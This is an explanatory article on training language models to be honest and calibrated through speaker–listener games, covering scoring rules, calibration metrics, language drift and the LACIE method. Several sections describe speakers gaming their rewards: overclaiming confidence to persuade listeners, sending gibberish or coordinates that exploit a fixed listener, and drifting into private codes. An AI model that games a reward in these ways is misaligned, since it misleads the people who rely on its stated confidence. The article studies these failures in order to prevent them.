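# Training language models to be honest and calibrated by rewarding how a listener responds

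## How a listener game works and what calibration means

Language models write fluent answers to almost any question, and people often ask them questions whose answers they can't check. These readers must judge an answer mostly by how confident it sounds, which is a poor guide to whether it is correct. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how most models that lack the relevant knowledge assert something false with complete confidence, while a few abstain, meaning they decline to make any claim.

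Listener games are one attempt to make language models honest and calibrated. One model, the speaker, writes a message. A second model or a person, the listener, reads it and responds, and researchers reward the speaker based on that response. They hope that if the reward falls whenever the message misleads the listener, the speaker will learn to sound as sure as it should. Whether this works depends heavily on the scoring, because a small change to it can train the speaker to deceive instead.

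### One training step

Suppose the question is when the Suez Canal opened. The training program stores the correct answer, called the ground truth, and hides it from both the speaker and the listener. The speaker writes a message, such as "It opened in 1869, I'm certain of that", and usually several alternative messages for the same question. The listener reads a message and responds by accepting or rejecting the answer, giving a probability that it is right, or choosing some further action. A scoring function converts the response into a number called the reward, in most games by comparing the response with the ground truth. A training algorithm then adjusts the speaker's parameters slightly to make messages like the well-rewarded ones more likely, and the program moves on to the next question.

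People are slow and expensive listeners, so most experiments use a simulated listener, a model that stands in for a person during training. It may be a fixed listener, which stays the same throughout, or a co-trained listener, which learns alongside the speaker. Either way it has to judge the message and not recall the answer for itself. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, a method that trains answers on whether a listener accepts them, went further and deleted the answer from the text before the listener saw it. (Names vary from paper to paper: the speaker also goes by prover, sender or policy, and the listener by reader, verifier, receiver or judge.)

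### What the reward can pay for

A shared-task reward depends on the two players succeeding together. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), for instance, a speaker describes one of several pictures and is rewarded if the listener picks the intended one. The listener can also learn from the same round. After a failed round in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), the program shows the listener the right object and trains it on the correction, but leaves the speaker unchanged.

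A persuasion reward gives the speaker credit for convincing the listener. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a sender model writes a message, a receiver model chooses an action, and training raises the sender's expected persuasion reward. An accuracy reward depends on how close the listener's belief comes to the truth. In Band and colleagues' version, the listener reads a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The speaker's reward is the logarithm of the probability the listener gave the correct answer.

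The canal example shows how much these rewards differ. The speaker is 60% confident that 1869 is right, and 60% of all the answers it holds with that confidence are correct. The listener's belief becomes 0.95 if the speaker says "certain" and 0.60 if it says "60%". The table gives the expected reward for each message.

| Reward | "Certain" | "60%" | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared task: 1 if the listener rightly accepts or rejects, accepting above 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | neither |
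| Persuasion: the listener's belief in the answer | 0.95 | 0.60 | "certain" |
| Accuracy: log of the probability the listener put on the truth | −1.23 | −0.67 | "60%" |
| Accuracy: the plain probability the listener put on the truth | 0.59 | 0.52 | "certain" |

The persuasion reward doesn't depend on the ground truth, so overclaiming to a credulous listener always increases it. A co-trained listener that had seen "certain" attached to many answers of this quality would learn to move its belief only to 0.60, and using the word would no longer increase the speaker's reward.

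The shared-task reward is the same for both messages here because both lead to the same decision. The rewards differ if a right acceptance earns one point, a wrong acceptance loses three, and a rejection scores zero. A sensible listener then accepts only when its confidence in the answer is above 0.75. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, "Certain" leads the listener to accept, for an expected loss of 0.6 points, while "60%" leads it to reject and lose nothing.

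The log score for "60%" is 0.6 × ln 0.60 + 0.4 × ln 0.40, or about −0.67. For "certain" it is 0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05, or about −1.23. Nearly all of that comes from the 40% of cases in which the listener is 95% sure of something false.

The reward in the last row favours exaggeration, although it looks like a reward for accuracy. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a weather forecaster thinks sun is 70% likely. Reporting 100% earns her an expected 0.70, while reporting what she believes earns 0.54. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters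 could not game by being dishonest. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is written as 1 or 0, and lower scores are better. In the canal example it is 0.24 for "60%" and 0.36 for "certain".

The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, but the Brier penalty for one answer never exceeds 1, while the log penalty is infinite when something happens that was given zero probability. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) show this in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* with a solar-flare forecasting contest, where one agency's average log score was infinite although its Brier score placed it third of four. A speaker rewarded by the log score therefore has a strong reason never to leave a listener completely certain.

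The score is proper for the listener's belief, but the speaker controls only the words, so the score can reward a speaker for misstating its own belief. Suppose a listener discounts everything it reads, moving to 0.45 on "60%" and to 0.60 on "80%". A speaker whose belief is 60% would then get a better expected log score by saying "80%". Band and colleagues account for this dependence on the listener by defining a speaker's calibration only with respect to a particular reader.

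### Measuring calibration

A speaker is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, and Brom (2026) points out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that it doesn't guarantee anything about a single answer.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and find the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. The following example uses a speaker that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right.

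| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **All** | **100** | **60** | **0.60** | | **ECE = 0.09** |

This speaker is overconfident in its two upper bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest, but ECE ignores the sign of each gap and so doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If all 100 answers go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.67 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE becomes 0.07. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used nine bins and gave them equal weight, while Band and colleagues used 20 weighted bins in some tests and 10 in others. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

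A worse problem appears with a second speaker, which gives the same 100 answers but labels every one "60%". All the answers fall into a single bin with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.60, so the speaker's ECE is exactly zero, which is better than the first speaker's. Yet the labels don't help a listener decide which answers to doubt, because the right and wrong answers have the same label.

AUROC detects the failure. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ties counted as half a win, the informative speaker in the table scores 0.74 and the constant speaker 0.50. The informative speaker also has the better Brier score, 0.20 against 0.24 (lower is better), because a proper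 score rewards telling cases apart as well as matching the average.

Real models come close to the constant speaker. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models gave their top confidence on roughly 87% to 97% of answers, with AUROC between 0.53 and 0.68. Training can lower ECE without fixing this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a Brier-based reward. ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model shifted among a few common confidence values until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

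The opposite failure also occurs. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a speaker can rank its answers well while giving the wrong numbers. On 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), one way of eliciting confidence from a DeepSeek model reached an AUROC of 0.92 with an ECE of 0.13. The model was right on 91% of the questions, but its average confidence was 78%. This failure is much easier to fix than giving every answer the same confidence, because a fixed adjustment can raise the numbers but can't create a ranking. ECE alone can miss the harder failure, so a result that reports only ECE deserves some suspicion.

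### Honesty, truthfulness and calibration

A calibrated speaker need not be honest. Under the definitions used here, from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), an AI system is honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only what is true. A system is calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right.

Truth, honesty and calibration don't guarantee one another. If a speaker is 60% confident that the canal opened in 1869 but says it is certain, the claim of certainty is dishonest even if the date is true. A speaker that is 90% confident in its answers and reports 90%, but is right half the time, is honest but badly calibrated. A speaker that reports the same confidence on every question may be perfectly calibrated, but it is dishonest if its beliefs vary from question to question.

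*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some researchers use "honesty" more loosely, to cover truthfulness and calibration too. A paper that claims to have made a model "more honest" may therefore mean that the model became more truthful, better calibrated, or more honest in the narrower sense.

Testing whether a model is honest in the strict sense requires some way to find out what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses one prompt to elicit a model's belief and another to elicit a statement under pressure, then counts a contradiction between the two as a lie. On this test, models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not reliably more honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty in this strict sense has no working definition where researchers can't tell what a model believes.

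An accuracy reward avoids the difficulty by comparing the listener's belief with the ground truth, without using the speaker's belief. It therefore rewards calibration in the listener directly and honesty in the speaker only indirectly. If the speaker's belief is its best guide to the truth and the listener takes words at face value, the speaker earns the most reward by passing on that belief. The reward also discourages misleading statements that are literally true, which a rule against falsehoods would allow. Evans and colleagues point out a risk in insisting on honesty alone. If training rewards false statements but penalises a system for saying what it disbelieves, the system may come to believe the falsehoods.

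### From reward to a changed speaker

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model's highly rewarded outputs more likely. GRPO, a common version, samples a group of responses to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

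The canal example shows why this needs many questions. When the answer is right, "certain" earns −0.05 and "60%" earns −0.51, so the training step favours overclaiming. When the answer is wrong, they earn −3.00 and −0.92, and the step should push much harder in the other direction. Dividing by the spread of rewards in the group can remove that difference in strength. If a group holds only these two messages, the better one always receives the same boost, however large the gap. "Certain" then gets the boost on 60% of questions and "60%" gets it on the other 40%, so training drifts towards "certain" even though the score is proper. Larger groups that mix right and wrong answers weaken this effect, but a proper score still doesn't guarantee that the updates favour calibrated messages.

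Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, making the preferred output more likely relative to the other. The usual form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the current model ranks more wrongly, and it needs no fresh samples during training. In a listener game, the listener's responses decide which message in a pair is preferred. Training then uses only the order of the two messages and ignores the size of the reward gap between them.

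RL and DPO both usually keep the speaker close to its starting point. RL uses a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a chosen coefficient times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the message's current probability to its probability before training. If a message is now ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3 times the coefficient. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO builds the same constraint into its objective. In a listener game, the penalty guards against the speaker finding phrases that happen to sway the simulated listener but would mean little to a person, and Band and colleagues included one for that reason. Some recent work on reasoning models drops the penalty, but *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that it still made long training runs more stable, provided the reference model was periodically replaced with a more recent copy of the model being trained.

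## Referential games, and how speakers and listeners drift into private codes

Two players can communicate perfectly in a code that nobody else understands, so a speaker needs something like a KL penalty to keep it using ordinary language. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of this in *Convention* (1969). In his signalling game, one player sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The other player sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both gain if the action fits the state.

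### Two opposite codes

Suppose a river crossing is passable half the time and flooded otherwise. A lookout can see the water and raises a blue or a red flag. A driver who can see only the flag either crosses or turns back. Both get a point if the driver crosses a passable river or turns back from a flooded one. The table gives their average score.

| Lookout's rule | Driver crosses on blue | Driver crosses on red | Driver always crosses |
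|---|---|---|---|
| Blue if passable, red if flooded | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red if passable, blue if flooded | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two opposite codes earn full marks, and the scoring favours neither. A driver who has learned one code will be wrong every time with a lookout who uses the other. The pair can also get stuck with no code at all. If the lookout always raises blue and the driver always crosses, neither can do better by changing alone, because the driver learns nothing from a flag that never changes and ignores the flag anyway.

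Lewis concluded that a signal means only what the speaker and listener's convention makes it mean, as Denamganaï (2026) puts it in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. This also applies to words about confidence, so a speaker and listener trained together could swap the meanings of "certain" and "doubtful" without losing any reward.

### The game with neural networks

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had neural networks play a version of Lewis's game with photographs. The program draws two pictures from a collection covering 463 everyday concepts, such as cats and cars, and tells the speaker which one is the target. The speaker sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, none of which means anything at the start. The listener sees the symbol and the same two pictures in random order,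 then picks one. Both networks learn by RL, with a reward of 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 otherwise.

After 50,000 games, every pair succeeded at least 99% of the time. One speaker design used only two symbols, even when 100 were available, and they corresponded loosely to living and non-living things. Two symbols can be enough because the speaker sees both pictures, so one symbol could mean "the more animal-like of the two". That code is enough to win the game, but it would be nearly useless for telling a person what is in a picture. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) reported the same result in pilot experiments, and mentioned an earlier study in which two robots developed a language that was little like any human one.

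Much of this depends on the choice of distractors, the pictures that are not the target. Denamganaï explains that coarse messages are enough when the distractors are random, but that the speaker has to mention a detail when the distractors differ from the target only in that detail. This applies to discriminative games, in which the listener compares candidates. In a generative game, the listener has to rebuild the target from the message alone, as in natural language autoencoders, and the score never depends on whether the same message would have suited a different target.

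Adding players makes a code less private. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, a population of networks that take turns as speaker and listener converges on shared symbols, and languages with more widely shared symbols are easier to learn. But the training includes no human language, so the code doesn't become more like English, and a person would still need the symbols translated.

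Lazaridou and colleagues brought the speaker's words closer to English by having it spend half its training naming objects in pictures with their usual labels. The speaker and listener still won their games. When the target was one of the labelled objects, the speaker used exactly the right label 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. The researchers then gave people the speaker's words for a new set of pictures, most of which showed things the speaker had no label for. People picked the right picture 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For example, all ten people who saw the word "dolphin" correctly chose a picture of the sea.

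### Choosing words by predicting the listener

Lewis's game doesn't explain how a speaker should choose among words that already have meanings. In Michael Frank and Noah Goodman's rational speech acts model (2012), the speaker chooses by predicting what the listener will infer from each word.

In one example, a table holds a red mug, a red bowl and a white mug, and the speaker may say only one word. The model starts with a literal listener, who rules out the objects the word doesn't fit and treats the rest as equally likely.

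| Word | Red mug | Red bowl | White mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "white" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "mug" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "bowl" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the column for the red bowl, the listener's probability is 1 after "bowl" and one-half after "red". A speaker who means the red bowl and picks words in proportion to these numbers therefore says "bowl" two-thirds of the time and "red" one-third. A speaker who means the red mug says "red" and "mug" half the time each, because the two words are equally good.

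A more sophisticated listener can now reason backwards from the speaker's choice of word. If it hears "red", it gives the red mug a weight of 1/2 and the red bowl a weight of 1/3, so the mug has a 60% chance and the bowl 40%. "Red" fits both objects equally well, but a speaker who meant the bowl would probably have said "bowl".

In the general form, the speaker chooses a word *u* for a target *t* with probability proportional to exp(α × [ln L(*t* | *u*) − cost(*u*)]), where L is the literal listener's belief and the cost might be the word's length. The number α sets how strongly the speaker favours the best word. The example used α = 1 and no costs. With α = 4, the speaker would choose "bowl" 16 times as often as "red".

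People adapt their words in roughly this way. *NeLLCom-Lex* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2025) uses records of a colour-naming game in which one player called a colour "green" when it appeared next to grey and blue, but the same colour was called "sage" next to two other greens. Readers presumably treat expressions of confidence similarly, so someone who reads "probably" can infer that the writer was not sure enough to write "certainly".

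### Drift away from ordinary language

Even networks that begin with good English can lose it and develop private codes once the reward depends only on the task. Researchers call this language drift. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, notes that human languages also change as speakers adapt to one another. But unlike a human community, whose members change together, a trained pair develops a language that others don't share.

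Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) collect examples of three kinds of drift in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. Grammar can decay, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". Words can change meaning, so that "an old teaching" refers to an old man. An agent's actions can also stop matching what it says, as when it agrees to one trade and then makes another.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a game that measures drift directly. The speaker translates a French caption into English, and the listener translates that English into German. Both networks are trained to translate before the game begins. The speaker's reward is the log probability that the listener gives to the correct German caption, so it does not score the English itself. The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human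 translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the listener learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, with rewards for fluency and for matching the image | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The German score rose by about eight points, while the English score fell by more than half. The speaker rendered one caption about an old man in a black jacket as "a old teaching black watching on the" followed by a string of "table"s, and the listener still produced the German word for "man". In one trained pair, "punk" had come to mean a child. The speaker used it in 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contained "child", although no training example linked the two words.

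Drift helped the pair very little. They got about three-quarters of the improvement in German even with the speaker frozen, because most of it came from the listener getting used to captions. The speakers that kept better English also produced better German in the end. The private code was a poor solution that training happened to find, so preventing it did not make the German worse here.

The two extra rewards prevent different failures. The fluency reward is the log probability of the message under a separate English language model, so a speaker could score well with a grammatical sentence about the wrong thing. The image reward depends on whether a separate model can match the English message to the photograph that the caption describes. Alone, the image reward barely helped, raising English BLEU from 12.4 to 14.2. Combining it with the fluency reward gave the best results, and Lee and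 colleagues found no swapped words like "punk" in that version.

Another remedy is to keep training on ordinary human text during the game, much as Lazaridou and colleagues did with picture labels. This works, but someone has to choose how much weight to give the human text. In the same translation game, Lu and colleagues found that a low weight let the English drift, while a high weight protected it but left German BLEU up to 3.6 points lower than with their own method.

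Their method, seeded iterated learning, borrows from theories of how languages pass between generations. It repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current speaker, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher in the game for a limited time.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many inputs.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, but only briefly.
5. Let the listener adjust to the new student, and start again.

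The short imitation step is meant to filter out oddities in the teacher's messages, since a student learns the regular patterns first. Consistent with this, a separate language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's in most cycles. In a toy version of Lewis's game, students that copied their teachers too thoroughly inherited more of the drift.

Ordinary game training raised German BLEU by 11.3 points and lowered English BLEU by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised German BLEU by 12.6 points and kept English at its starting level. When the researchers stopped iterated learning partway and went back to ordinary game training, the English began to collapse immediately. So the pressure to drift persists, and a remedy has to stay in place throughout training.

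*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, ran the training for longer. Mixing in human text kept the English steady for about 150,000 steps and then failed suddenly. Giving the human text more weight only delayed the failure, which came when the two goals began to push the speaker's parameters in opposite directions. Iterated learning did not collapse this way, but its speakers gave lower probability to human-written sentences. Adding human text to the teacher's training avoided the collapse and reversed part of that drop.

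Zhang and colleagues measure how the meaning of each word changes. For example, they average all the colours that a trained speaker calls "green", do the same for people, and take the distance between the two averages. A similar method could be used for confidence words, by comparing how often claims marked "probably" are right before and after training.

### A listener that is too sure of itself

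The listener in the translation game learned alongside the speaker, so the pair could come to use "punk" to mean a child. A speaker can still end up producing nonsense when it is trained against a fixed listener, which doesn't adapt to it. Wang, White and colleagues (2021) traced this to listeners that are confident about messages unlike any in their training data, in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*.

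Their game uses simple images of coloured shapes, with one target and two distractors. They first trained listeners on correct captions such as "blue circle" and froze them. They then trained speakers to write messages of up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to maximise the log probability that a frozen listener assigned to the target. Some pairs had a vocabulary of the 15 tokens that occur in the captions. Others had the roughly 51,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, nearly all of which were absent from the listener's training captions. The researchers tested each speaker on new games, with the listener it had trained with and with listeners it had not.

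| Vocabulary | Success with training listener | Success with new listeners | Share of tokens from the captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

Guessing would succeed 33% of the time, so the speaker with the large vocabulary communicated almost nothing to a new listener. It had stopped using words for shapes and colours and instead used strings of unrelated tokens that happened to trigger the right response in one network. A test on new games with the old listener would not have revealed this, because the speaker with the large vocabulary did better on that test.

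An ideal listener would assign equal probability to the three images when given gibberish, but the single listener assigned nearly all of it to one image. The gibberish came from speakers trained against a single listener, and that training had selected messages that make such a listener confident. The result therefore shows that a speaker can find and exploit false confidence, which is what matters for training, but not that the listener is confident about every meaningless string.

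Wang and colleagues replaced the single listener with an ensemble of up to 30 listeners, trained on different data and from different random starting points. They rewarded the speaker with the log of the average probability that the listeners assigned to the target. The listeners all interpret real captions correctly but respond to gibberish in different ways, so their average prediction for gibberish is uncertain.

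A made-up example shows why this changes the reward. Suppose a string of odd tokens makes one listener 98% sure of the target. With only that listener, the speaker's reward is ln 0.98, or −0.02, close to the maximum of 0. If the other 29 listeners are no better than chance on average, the group's average belief in the target is about 0.355 and the reward falls to −1.04. A plain caption that makes every listener 92% sure gets −0.08 in either case, which is slightly worse than the odd string with one listener but much better with the group.

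As the group grew, the gap between training listeners and new ones closed. With 30 listeners, the share of tokens from the captions rose from 1% to 48%, and the messages moved closer in meaning to the true captions, though they were still far from good English and repeated many words. The researchers also tried dropout, which needs less compute and imitates a group by switching off random parts of one network. The listener remained just as sure of gibberish, and the speakers still failed with new listeners.

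The paper attributes the improvement to better calibration, here meaning that the listener's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar messages. That is plausible, and the failure of dropout supports it. But a speaker facing 30 listeners also has to find messages that work on many different networks, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since the ensemble has both effects.

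### Tests with human listeners

More recent studies start from large pretrained models and test the trained speaker on people. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, the speaker describes the same four pictures repeatedly over a 20-round game. In each training round, it proposes four descriptions, and a simulated listener guesses the picture from each. The program marks the shortest successful description as better than any that is longer or fails, and trains the speaker on those pairs. This training uses no human conversations beyond those the models had already learned from.

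With human listeners and photographs, the speaker's messages became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The speaker develops a kind of code, for example by dropping "with triangle tail" once the listener knows which figure it means, but the listener can follow the code because they were there when it formed. People also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained on success alone.

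The reward had to include both success and brevity. A speaker trained on success alone was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% during a game. A speaker trained only to be brief reduced a GPT-5-mini listener's accuracy to nearly chance.

In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) reward a speaker model for where a listener is predicted to look during a description. They first trained a listener model to predict a gaze position for each word, using about 17,000 recordings of people's eye movements as they heard objects described. They then used it to train the speaker, Molmo, a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. One reward is given if the predicted gaze lands on the target at any moment. Another credits each word for how much closer it brings the gaze to the target. For comparison, they trained other speakers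 with an ordinary listener model that only points at a spot in the image.

| Speaker | Average words | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.4 | 75.2% |
| Gaze reaches the target at any moment | 9.5 | 80.0% |
| Each word brings the gaze closer | 4.0 | 75.5% |
| Ordinary listener makes the right final choice | 18.1 | 86.0% |
| People's own descriptions | 3.4 | 92.5% |

The case for gaze rewards in particular is modest. They clearly make descriptions shorter, but the speaker that used four words was hardly more accurate than before training, and the most accurate speaker did not use gaze. Adding a length penalty to the ordinary listener's reward came close to the best gaze-trained speaker on a combined measure of brevity and success, although the researchers tried this only with a machine listener. The benefits also did not carry over cleanly to two other models, which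 the researchers attributed partly to reusing Molmo's settings.

The ways speakers exploited their listeners are more relevant to honesty training. One speaker trained with the ordinary listener put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of a word, which garbled the speech people heard. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener model more chances to find the target. Another speaker occasionally gave image coordinates, which the listener model could use but a person can't. When Wright and Suhr removed the KL penalty from one of the gaze-trained speakers, its training reward rose further while its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens.

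### What carries over to honesty training

A speaker trained for honesty could go wrong in the same way. If a co-trained listener learns that "certain" means 60%, its beliefs may be perfectly calibrated while a person who reads the same word is badly misled. Testing the same listener on new questions wouldn't expose this, just as new games didn't expose the nonsense in the shapes experiment. The speaker has to be tested with listeners that played no part in its training, preferably people. An ensemble protects against the quirks of individual listeners only where its members disagree. If every listener trusts a confident tone, averaging 30 of them rewards the speaker just as much for overstating its confidence.

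The rewards carry over less well. The log of the listener's belief in the target has the same form as Band and colleagues' accuracy reward, and it is a proper score. But in a referential game the speaker always knows which object is the target, so the best message always leaves the listener completely certain, and the speaker never has a reason to express doubt. To teach calibration, a game has to include questions that the speaker may get wrong.

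The speaker in these games also has no motive to mislead, because both players lose the reward if the listener picks the wrong object. Using "punk" to mean "child" is bad English, but it deceived nobody in the game. A speaker may have a motive to mislead when the players' interests conflict. Economists study this situation in "cheap talk" games, where messages don't directly affect the payoffs and speakers are free to lie. Rewarding brevity in such a situation could lead a speaker to mislead the listener even without false statements. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* gives the example of a model that recommends a product quickly and successfully by leaving out something important the buyer would have wanted to know.

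## LACIE, which trains answers on whether a listener accepts them

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues called their method Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence, or LACIE. In their game, the speaker answers a trivia question in a sentence or two, and the listener decides from the wording alone whether to accept the answer. Training favours right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. They used trivia because language models often get it wrong, which gives the speaker a reason to express doubt.

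### Explicit and implicit markers

Some markers of confidence are explicit, such as "I'm 100% sure", "I think" or "Confidence: 6/10". Others are implicit, such as tone, extra detail or a claim to experience. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found models backing up answers with memories they can't have, such as seeing a film "on the big screen". People hear even statements without any marker as confident assertions, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

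LACIE can in principle change any wording that affects the listener, because the researchers don't specify which words count as confident. A method that corrects only stated percentages would not change implicit markers of confidence.

### From one question to a set of training pairs

The researchers took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with lists of acceptable answers. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote ten responses to each question, with enough randomness that the answers and tone varied. A second prompt extracted the final answer, usually one to three words. This answer counted as right only if it exactly matched one on the list, so a correct answer in other wording was marked wrong.

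The listener was also Mistral-7B, prompted to pretend it knew nothing about the world and to accept an answer if it sounded confident. Models have difficulty following this instruction, and when the speaker and listener were the same model, the listener accepted most answers. The program therefore replaced the answer with a tag wherever it appeared in the response. For example, the listener might see only that the speaker is "100% sure" that somebody wrote *Paradise Lost*.

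Even when the answer is masked, the rest of a response can give it away. The published prompt also has a separate slot for the final answer after the masked response, and the paper doesn't explain what fills it.

The listener gives a probability of accepting each response. The researchers set the threshold for acceptance at 0.66, the median for the training data, so about half the responses counted as accepted, however confident they sounded overall. A threshold of 0.5 would have produced fewer rejections to learn from, because most of the responses sounded fairly confident.

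Each response now has one of four outcomes, which the researchers ranked as follows:

1. The answer is right and the listener accepts it, or it is wrong and the listener rejects it. These two outcomes tie.
2. The answer is right but the listener rejects it.
3. The answer is wrong but the listener accepts it.

Suppose the question is "Who was Australia's first prime minister?" and the right answer is Edmund Barton. The responses and probabilities below are made up.

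| | Response | Listener's probability | Outcome | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I'm very sure it was Edmund Barton." | 0.93 | right, accepted | 1 |
| B | "Edmund Barton, at a guess. Confidence: 25%." | 0.20 | right, rejected | 2 |
| C | "Alfred Deakin. I know because I've read his letters." | 0.85 | wrong, accepted | 3 |
| D | "Perhaps Alfred Deakin, but I'm not sure." | 0.30 | wrong, rejected | 1 |

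Four responses make six possible pairs. A and D tie, which leaves five pairs for DPO:

- A over B favours confidence in a right answer.
- D over C favours doubt about a wrong answer.
- A over C and B over C favour a right answer over a confident wrong one.
- D over B favours a wrong answer over a right one, because the listener was right to reject D and wrong to reject B.

The ranking allows only these five kinds of pair. The researchers used 2,757 pairs of each kind, or 13,785 in all, and trained each speaker for at most 250 steps.

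A fifth of the pairs rank D above B, which is odd because it makes a wrong answer more likely than a right one. No pair ranks a confident right answer above a hedged wrong one. The ranking mainly rewards matching tone to correctness and gives the speaker only a weak incentive to be right more often.

The speaker can't look up whether its answer to a new question is right, but it can learn to use confident wording for the kinds of question it usually gets right and doubtful wording for the kinds it usually gets wrong.

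The ranking also treats the listener's response as only accept or reject. The researchers later assigned points to the outcomes for human listeners: +1 for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, −0.5 for rejecting a right answer and −1 for accepting a wrong one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, accepting it earns 2*p* − 1 on average and rejecting it earns 1 − 1.5*p*, so accepting is better when *p* is above about 57%. A speaker that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure should therefore both aim for acceptance, and neither gains by conveying how sure it is. A proper scoring rule applied to the listener's probability would reward speakers for conveying that difference.

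### Results with the simulated listener

The researchers trained three models, each in a base version and in a chat version that its developer had tuned to follow instructions. They compared LACIE with the same models before this training and with DPO on correctness, which trains a model to prefer right answers to wrong ones without using the listener. The table gives AUROC on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, using the listener's probability of acceptance as the confidence.

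| Speaker | No training | Correctness only | LACIE | Abstentions before and after LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1%, 25% |
| Llama3-8B, base | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 13%, 35% |
| Llama3-70B, base | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 13%, 33% |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 14%, 29% |
| Llama3-8B, chat | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 3%, 8% |
| Llama3-70B, chat | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 2%, 5% |

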